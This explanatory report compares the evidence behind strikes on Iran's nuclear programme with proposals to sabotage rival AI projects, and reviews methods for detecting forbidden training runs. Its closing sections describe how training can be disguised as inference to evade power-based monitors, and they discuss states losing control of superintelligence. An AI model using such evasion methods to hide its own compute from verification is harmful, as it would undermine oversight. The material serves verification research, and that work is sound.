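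Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, which combine how much uranium a plant processes with how far it separates the isotopes. By the standard formula, making enough 90 per cent enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. It takes about 62 if the plant starts from uranium enriched to 60 per cent, as Iran could, and leaves 20 per cent in the waste, so Iran had already done roughly 99 per cent of the work.

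In May 2025 Fordow was running about 1,220 advanced IR-6 centrifuges. If each did 5 units of enrichment work a year, together they did about 17 a day, enough to finish enriching one bomb's worth of uranium in under four days. Rearranging the centrifuges would have taken extra time. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public estimate that May was "probably less than one week".

That estimate covered the uranium for a first bomb. Iran would then have had to turn the uranium from gas into metal, shape it into a core, surround the core with precisely timed explosives, and make the device small and sturdy enough for a missile. Inspectors confirmed in mid-May that no nuclear material had entered the uranium metal production area at Isfahan, although its equipment was ready to operate.

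Officials did not always distinguish between enriching uranium, building a bomb and being able to deliver it. On 19 June 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Iran could complete a weapon in a couple of weeks if its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, decided to do so. Two days earlier, CNN had reported an American intelligence assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to make a bomb and deliver it to a target. A crude device would have taken less time than a missile warhead, but two weeks would have been enough for little more than enrichment.

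Breakout time still helped to estimate how long an attacker had to strike. The uranium metal for a bomb core takes up about a litre and a half, so an attacker might never have found it once Iran had made it. But Iran could already move its 60 per cent uranium in portable cylinders. On 13 June its foreign minister told the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials.

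### What each government cited in June 2025

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed on 13 June that Iran had recently taken steps it had never taken before towards making nuclear weapons. He said it could have a bomb within a year, or within a few months. The Israeli army said Iran had made progress on components for a bomb, but Israel did not publish documents that outsiders could check. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that Israel had shared its intelligence with American officials, who were not convinced Iran had decided to build a weapon.

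If Israel was right about the components, it had better evidence of Iran's purpose than inspectors had found. But a government might do such research whether it wanted a bomb or only the ability to build one quickly. The uranium was just as ambiguous, since Iran could have made it to bargain with, to keep its options open, or as a step towards a weapon.

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate on 25 March 2025 that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also described Iran's uranium stock as unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. When reporters reminded Trump of her testimony on 17 June, he replied, "I don't care what she said." She later wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. That statement was about Iran's capability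 and did not withdraw her judgment that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

The IAEA's findings were mostly about the past. Its director told the Board in June that the agency had detected man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, inspectors concluded on 31 May that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but they had "no credible indications" of a current one. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement (UN Geneva, *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying*, 2025).

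The Board based that finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain undeclared material and activities. Like Iraq under Resolution 1441, Iran had to account for itself, and its failure to do so counted against it. That failure was a good reason for more inspections and for pressure on Iran, but it was not evidence that Iran was assembling a bomb in June 2025. Grossi later told NBC News that inspectors had found no "systematic and structured programme to manufacture nuclear weapons", though they could not tell whether Iran intended to build one, as Dawn reported.

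Trump attacked Iran in 2025 although US intelligence agencies had told him that it was not building a nuclear weapon. In 2007 Bush had cited the agencies' doubts when he refused to bomb Syria's reactor.

### What the bombs destroyed

American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The IAEA could judge the results only from commercial satellite images. It expected "very significant damage" at Fordow and saw signs of direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz. Iran reported more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel before a ceasefire on 24 June.

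| Who judged | When (2025) | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Hours after the American strike | The enrichment sites were "completely and totally obliterated" |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, in a preliminary report described by CNN | 24 June | A delay of months, with low confidence |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Key facilities destroyed; years to rebuild them |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | A delay of many years, which could last if Iran could not get at its nuclear material |
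| Grossi | Late June | Iran could be enriching again within months |
| Pentagon | 2 July | A delay of one to two years |

Several of these judgments could be true together, because a few centrifuges can be running long before anyone rebuilds a plant. The Israeli condition mattered most, because if Iran could recover its 60 per cent uranium, it would need only the last 62 units of enrichment work for each bomb. A single group of 174 IR-6 centrifuges could do that in under four weeks. The group would fit in a small building, and nobody knew how many centrifuges Iran had in storage.

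The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, saw no sign in September that Iran had moved uranium away from its three main nuclear sites, but did not know where in those sites the uranium was. The United States had blocked three tunnel entrances at Isfahan, and Iran had regained access to at least one of them.

The strikes also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff for safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. That autumn Iran agreed to a process for resuming inspections, but it cancelled the agreement after the IAEA's Board passed another resolution in November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Governments lost their best information about Iran's uranium, so any case for another attack would depend more on inference.

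### The grounds for war in February 2026

Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, the agency told governments on 27 February that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, although Iran had let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities at least once since June 2025. The bombing began the next day, and the opening strikes killed Khamenei.

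Trump said on 28 February that the aim was to remove "imminent threats". He accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear programme and of developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. A week earlier his envoy, Steve Witkoff, had said Iran was probably a week from having material for a bomb. That had been a fair estimate of breakout time before the June 2025 strikes, but afterwards Iran would have needed an enrichment plant that nobody had publicly identified to produce the material that fast.

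Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different reason on 2 March. He said Washington had known that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would respond by hitting American forces, so the United States struck first to reduce its casualties. On this account, an attack on American troops may well have been close, but only because an American ally was about to start a war, and this was not evidence that Iran was close to having a bomb. Rubio's reason also depends on Washington having been unable to stop Israel. According to an AP report in CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, Netanyahu nearly ordered new strikes in late 2026 but held off after failing to get American support. His office denied the report.

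Officials who had seen the intelligence disagreed about whether the threat from Iran was imminent. Reuters reported on 1 March that the Pentagon had told congressional staff there was no sign Iran had planned to attack American forces first. Joe Kent, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on 17 March, saying Iran had posed no imminent threat to the United States. Ratcliffe rejected that view at a Senate hearing the next day.

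In her written statement for the same hearing, Gabbard said the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had since made no effort to rebuild it. She left this passage out when she spoke. Under questioning she said that Iran still intended to rebuild, and that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent. Her written statement contradicts Trump's claim about rebuilding, at least for enrichment, but it does not show what had happened to the uranium, which Iran could keep in a tunnel without rebuilding its enrichment programme.

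### Striking while Iran was weak

The administration had a better argument than imminence. By early 2026 Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. But Rubio said Iran was making over 100 missiles a month, while its opponents could build only six or seven interceptors. Within a year or 18 months, he argued, Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could attack its nuclear programme without suffering intolerable damage. Iran could then dig out its uranium and finish a bomb safely.

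On this argument, a government that waits for proof could get it too late to act on it. In the earlier formula, if F is 40, M is 60 and a successful strike costs 20, a government should strike when the probability is above 0.5. If Iran's missiles raise the cost of a successful strike to 50, the threshold becomes 40/50, or 0.8. At a cost of 60 it reaches 1, and even certainty would not justify an attack. Begin faced a similar problem at Osirak, but the reactor's start-up would have ended his chance to strike within weeks, not gradually as Iran's growing arsenal would have.

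The argument is preventive in RAND's sense, whatever the administration called it, and it extends the 2002 doctrine from emerging weapons to the defences that might one day protect them. It would also justify attacking almost any hostile state that was temporarily weak and rearming. Applying it to Iran still requires an estimate of how likely Iran was to build a bomb while its missiles protected it, and Gabbard's statement suggested that Iran had not started the enrichment this would require. A weak Iran was also more likely to make concessions, and negotiators had met two days before the attack.

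Iran could still do harm despite its weakness, and its missile count had been a poor guide to how much. After an April ceasefire, the two sides signed a memorandum in June under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the deal soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. In early December Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

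The war did not reveal where the uranium was. The IAEA's first report since the fighting began, issued in June 2026, left its assessment of the nuclear programme largely unchanged, according to The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran nuclear programme*.

### Had the standard of evidence changed since 2003?

| | Iraq, March 2003 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Intelligence papers and Powell's briefing | Detailed IAEA figures; Israeli claims of weapons work without documents | Mainly speeches and interviews |
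| Inspectors | In the country until two days before the invasion | In the main enrichment plants that week | Shut out of the bombed sites for eight months |
| American agencies | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons and is rebuilding its nuclear programme | Iran is not building a nuclear weapon | Iran has not tried to rebuild enrichment |
| Leaders' main argument | Iraq has forbidden weapons and wants more | Iran could build a bomb quickly | Iran is a threat now and may soon be too well armed to stop |

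The public had far better evidence of Iran's nuclear capability in 2025 than of Iraq's in 2003, and American intelligence was more cautious. The public had less information for judging the case for war in 2026 than in 2003, when the Bush administration at least presented a long, checkable case to the Security Council, even if much of it was wrong.

By June 2025, capability had largely replaced proof of intent as the grounds for a strike. In 2002 officials felt obliged to argue that Saddam was actively seeking a bomb, but in 2025 Trump dismissed his own agencies' judgment about whether Iran had decided to build one, because he thought its capability was dangerous enough. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since outsiders may never learn of a leader's decision, and with a breakout time of four days they might learn of it too late to find the uranium.

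But a capability test gives a government little reason to refrain from building a bomb, because its enemies will attack whether or not it has decided to build one. The test also needs a limit, since other states without nuclear weapons can enrich uranium too. In 2025 that limit could have been Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By 2026 the administration was also counting missiles and drones, and it did not say how many would justify an attack.

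### Uranium, access and policy at the end of 2026

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran gave them no access to any nuclear facility in the quarter before September 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In the following quarter they saw only the Bushehr power station, Murphy reported on 19 November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The 440.9 kilograms remain unaccounted for. Iran announced a plant at Isfahan the day before the first attack, and the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

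The United States, Britain, France and Germany said on 19 November that there was no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran, China and Russia replied the same day that inspections must wait for an end to hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran has a real grievance, and no state would welcome inspectors whose findings might help an enemy choose targets. But the refusal lets Iran hide whatever it has done with the uranium.

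Iran has not announced that it wants a bomb and still calls its programme peaceful, but the politics have shifted. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of defence doctrine and of membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* (2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security commission said that withdrawal bills were ready, pending a decision by the state, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran formally remains in the treaty.

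New suspicions about Iran are accumulating. In late November Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, without saying where or how advanced the work was. The Institute for Science and International Security reported rapid construction that month at a fortified site inside a mountain at Bahjatabad, 62 kilometres from the Isfahan nuclear site. The institute thought the site might be for missiles or other weapons but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. In 1999 an American team settled a similar question at Kumchang-ri by inspecting the tunnels, but nobody has arranged such a visit to Bahjatabad. In early December Trump said that new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense".

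## Proposals to act early against rival AI projects

In 2026 part of the argument for attacking Iran was that it might soon be too well armed to stop. Some strategists expect governments to reason the same way about artificial intelligence (AI). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it could succeed, and should make this threat openly. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

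### Why a state might not wait

AI companies produce a model through a training run, a computation that runs on many specialised chips for weeks or months. Several American companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual tasks, as Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Superintelligence is a stronger term, usually meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all such tasks.

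Superintelligence could cause a very large shift in power because it might speed up the invention of every other weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state with sole control of it might locate its rivals' nuclear submarines or build an effective missile defence, and so escape nuclear retaliation. The shift could also be fast. If AI systems took over AI research completely, in what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", a developer might run 10,000 copies of an artificial researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The leading state might then stay ahead indefinitely, and a rival without a working nuclear deterrent would have little chance of catching up.

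Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that a state could lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger other countries whatever the developer intended. Israel's case for attacking Osirak and al-Kibar depended on Iraq and Syria wanting a bomb. A government that fears an accident has reason to stop a project even in a friendly country, and even when the evidence shows that its purpose is peaceful.

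With losses this large, a government applying the earlier threshold formula could act on almost no evidence. If a wrongful strike does 40 units of harm (F) and leaving a real project alone does 40,000 (M), the threshold is about one in a thousand, a tenth of Cheney's 1 per cent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Cold War mutual assured destruction. They think MAIM already describes how the leading AI powers stand, since each could disrupt the others' projects, and they want governments to make the arrangement more stable.

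A state worried about a rival's project would begin with espionage. It could then secretly sabotage training runs, and after that launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. If those failed, it might attack the same targets physically, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The last resort would be wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them.

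They write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This predicts when an attack would happen, but their account of MAIM gives no minimum probability or confidence level that a rival should reach before attacking, and no rule for what a government should do when the evidence is inconclusive.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only run AI services for consumers. They argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, which could show whether a site was being used to create a dangerous model. They also suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, though they call this speculative. Such a system could read a developer's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing secrets.

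Inspections under threat of attack would put much of the burden of proof on the suspected state, as Resolution 1441 did with Iraq. A government that refused inspections to protect its companies' secrets could look much like one hiding a bid for dominance.

### Unclear red lines

Researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote some of the main criticisms of MAIM. Oscar Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that they were not speaking for their organisations. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* in September 2025.

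Hendrycks's example of a red line was thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is the last point at which a rival could react. Foreign governments would also have trouble telling when a project was close to the line. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training.

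A company might therefore cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that fully automated AI research is a useful red line, and that under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also denied that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals apparently do not want to test the threshold.

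The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because it may be harder to tell whether an AI project has crossed the line. The American threat is vague about how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but everyone would know if the power grid had failed. A foreign government might not know that a company's AI systems had stopped needing human researchers.

MIRI also found the plan for inspections circular. Under the plan, a state would obtain inspections by threatening to punish violations, but it needs inspections to detect violations.

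MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders could monitor more easily. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. The threshold is also a test of capability, like the one Trump applied to Iran's enriched uranium in 2025. A rival would need good evidence that the chips existed, but would not have to show what their owner meant to do with them. MIRI does not say how certain the rival would have to be.

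### What sabotage would achieve

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier version if something damages it. Stuxnet, the computer worm built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the exercises MIRI's essay describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down. MIRI admits that these exercises are a limited sample.

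A physical attack on a rival's AI projects would have to hit many sites. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that AI projects are vulnerable because they depend on fragile supply chains and on huge data centres that are hard to bury. They described security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". In their view, sabotage could be useful even if it did not stop a project. It could warn the rival that worse will follow, and the threat of it would make the rival spend money on protection when it might have spent that money on research.

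Delaying a rival AI project may be worthwhile, but the value of the delay depends on what each side does with the time. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq built a larger programme in secret. A state whose data centres were attacked would have a similar reason to disperse and hide them.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a rival protected its projects, rejected demands for openness and continued despite earlier sabotage, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a government might protect its data centres only because someone had attacked them. American analysts made a similar mistake when they treated Iraq's concealment as evidence of guilt.

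### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

The United States and China, the main rivals in AI, both have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran when Israel or the United States bombed them. Delaney thinks fear of retaliation might restrain China, especially from physical attacks on American soil. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

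The political scientist James Fearon questions whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions. If he is right, a state with a secure arsenal would lose much less from a rival's superintelligence than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, at least while the rival kept it under control. But Karl Mueller, who led RAND's 2006 study of striking first, points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government might therefore attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

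Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of escalation comes from the race for superintelligence itself, and that clear warnings and agreed steps would reduce it. They do not explain how a state could physically attack a nuclear power without risking nuclear war. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

This difference greatly affects how much evidence a government should require. Suppose an attack has a one-in-five chance of causing a nuclear war, and a nuclear war would be as bad as a rival's superintelligence, a loss of 40,000. This adds 8,000 to the expected loss from attacking, whether or not the rival's project is dangerous. F is now 8,040 and the harm from a successful strike on a real project (C) is 8,000, so the threshold rises from one in a thousand to about one in five.

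If covert sabotage had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a nuclear war, and worked just as well, the threshold would be about 1 per cent. A government could therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence for a missile strike than for covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues set out the escalating steps but do not say how much evidence any of them should require.

### How likely are such attacks?

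Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones are true. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is considering sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear deterrence may still protect China |
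| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | About 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down | About 60% | It may continue in protected sites or think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM would prove correct as a prediction. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. That might lead to war, or the two countries might keep competing and sabotaging each other.

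RAND's framework for preventive attack comes from Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. In the framework, the pressure to attack depends on how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well preventive measures would work, what downsides those measures would have, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

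The pressure to attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI. A government could hold all these beliefs about the future without any new evidence about a particular foreign project. The framework is meant to explain when states feel this pressure, and its published summary sets no standard of evidence for attacking.

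Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. This does not necessarily contradict Delaney, because his second claim covers cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In MAIM's best-known scenario, China falls behind and sabotages the leading American project. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests the greater danger may come from a country that already has AGI and wants to stop others from catching up. Such a country might have better means of attacking and more to lose by waiting.

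### Preparing instead of attacking

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand dangerous developments in AI, whichever country makes them. The country would make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

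Mazarr's similar plan includes formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends that the United States gather more intelligence, keep investing in AI, and disperse, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure. Much of this conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side being able to see and damage the other's projects. If one country followed Mazarr's advice while the other followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, the second might see the first's precautions as preparation for a bid for dominance.

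The main advantage of these plans is that a government can adopt them without proving anything about a foreign project. If superintelligence never arrives, the country will have spent money on unnecessary precautions, but it will not have started a war. The plans are less reassuring if a single breakthrough could defeat every defence. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, without giving either side a comprehensive advantage all at once.

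### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest, of the research organisation GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider how the United States could make other countries less tempted to attack its AI projects. They suggest that it show it would not use powerful AI to threaten those countries' survival, even if it became able to. It could do this by making public promises, changing who controls military uses of AI, or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide how AI models behave.

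Such promises are hard to make believable. The gains from dominating everyone else might be so large that no ordinary penalty would deter the United States from breaking its word. Its intentions could also change under a new president or because it had become so powerful.

But the promises may not have to be completely convincing, because rivals are also unsure whether AI can give any country such dominance and whether the United States is about to achieve it. Suppose a rival gives each of these a probability of 0.5, and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the United States would use its dominance to destroy the rival's independence. The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 per cent. If American restraint cuts the 0.4 to 0.1, the danger falls to 2.5 per cent, and a rival that attacks only when the danger is above 5 per cent would hold back. If the rival were certain that American dominance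 was coming, the same restraint would cut the danger only from 40 per cent to 10, and the rival would still attack.

A government can exercise restraint without knowing anything about a rival's projects, but the rival needs evidence that the restraint is genuine. Restraint also does little about accidents, since a government's promise not to misuse a superintelligence offers no protection if the government loses control of the system.

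### Positions in Washington and Beijing

American politicians have talked more about winning the AI race than about restraint. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China would not sit idle while the United States completed it. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start.

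Earlier in 2026 Mazarr had seen little sign that either the American or the Chinese government expected a sudden, decisive shift in power. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a more gradual contest. Either government could change its mind if a rival made an unexpected advance.

A US-China channel on AI was also announced in September 2026. It could let one government ask the other about a suspicious project before deciding whether to sabotage it. But talks alone would not let either country inspect the other's data centres the way the United States inspected the site at Kumchang-ri.

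## What could count as evidence of a forbidden AI project

The Americans who inspected Kumchang-ri could tell from the shape of the tunnels that nobody was building a reactor there. Inspectors would learn much less from the layout of a data centre, because the same servers can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

Governments have not yet agreed on what to forbid. Some proposals limit the number of operations (individual additions and multiplications) in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that named a limit. One would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, another those above 10²⁵, and the other two only those above 10²⁷. By a common estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Only two of the four proposals would have banned that run.

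### What outsiders can see

AI chips produce so much heat that large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps them from public sources, searches satellite pictures for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then checks building permits and company statements. Its analysts estimate a site's power from the type, size and number of its cooling units. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about 80 per cent of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Some errors are larger, as when the analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

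By November 2026 Epoch AI had mapped about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be from 30 to 78 per cent. Much of the rest is probably used for ordinary business, so finding an unmapped data centre is weak evidence of a secret project.

Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that searched satellite images for data centres. In tests it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

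A program that finds every hidden data centre can still produce mostly false alarms, because most large buildings are not data centres. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 buildings, ten of which are hidden data centres. If its program finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, the agency will have about 1,000 false alarms to sort through.

Satellite pictures are better for following construction than for finding a site or seeing what happens inside it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. They can also expose false claims. On 21 April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. A rival that believed the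 announcement would have thought the project was months further along than it was. Company announcements are poor evidence of progress because companies exaggerate to attract publicity and investors.

### Training a model or serving customers

A company may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and run them for the public. Outsiders often don't know which company is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with the computing power of about 199,000 H100s, but marks its probable user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

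Companies often rent space for their servers in a shared data centre, so one building can have several users with different purposes. Shared data centres account for roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to Lawfare. An attack on one tenant could destroy the others' equipment too. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

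Electricity use can be a better sign of what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results. They repeat this about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls fairly regularly. Running a finished model for customers, called inference, usually produces a more irregular pattern.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it training and running 17 AI models and doing 25 kinds of other work. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried to disguise training as inference, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The software still detected most of the disguises, though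 one often evaded it until the researchers added another test. Using this method on a rival's chips would require physical access and probably inspectors who stayed on site.

A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. In five-minute observations they detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With 288 such observations a day, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms daily. They therefore devised a second test that combines successive readings and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent for a whole run. Over a day it caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise roughly doubled the computing needed to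 train a model equally well.

Even with these error rates, alarms could mislead a government looking for a rare violation. Suppose inspectors put meters on 1,000 data centres, one of which is secretly training a model using the most effective disguise. They would have an 87 per cent chance of catching it and should expect about one false alarm from the other 999. An alarm would therefore be right slightly less than half the time, so it would be a good reason to inspect a site but not to bomb it.

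The regular rhythm that the meter detects does not always come from training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference or a repetitive scientific calculation could produce a similar pattern. They have also not yet tested the method on a real data centre. Even proof of training would not show that the model was forbidden, since an agreement might allow smaller training runs or adjustments to existing models.

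### How soon a project could become dangerous

The IAEA could compare Iran's uranium with the fixed amount it treats as enough for one bomb. Nobody knows the equivalent amount of computing for a dangerous AI system, and that amount may be falling as developers find methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that any limit on computing would have to fall over time to keep covering the same danger.

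Estimates of how quickly methods improve can change a forecast far more than a new satellite picture can. Suppose a project can carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous capability currently requires eight times as many. If better methods halve the requirement every eight months, the project will reach the capability in two years without any new chips. If the requirement halves every two years, it will take six years. Two analysts who agree about every building and chip in the project could therefore disagree by four years about the date.

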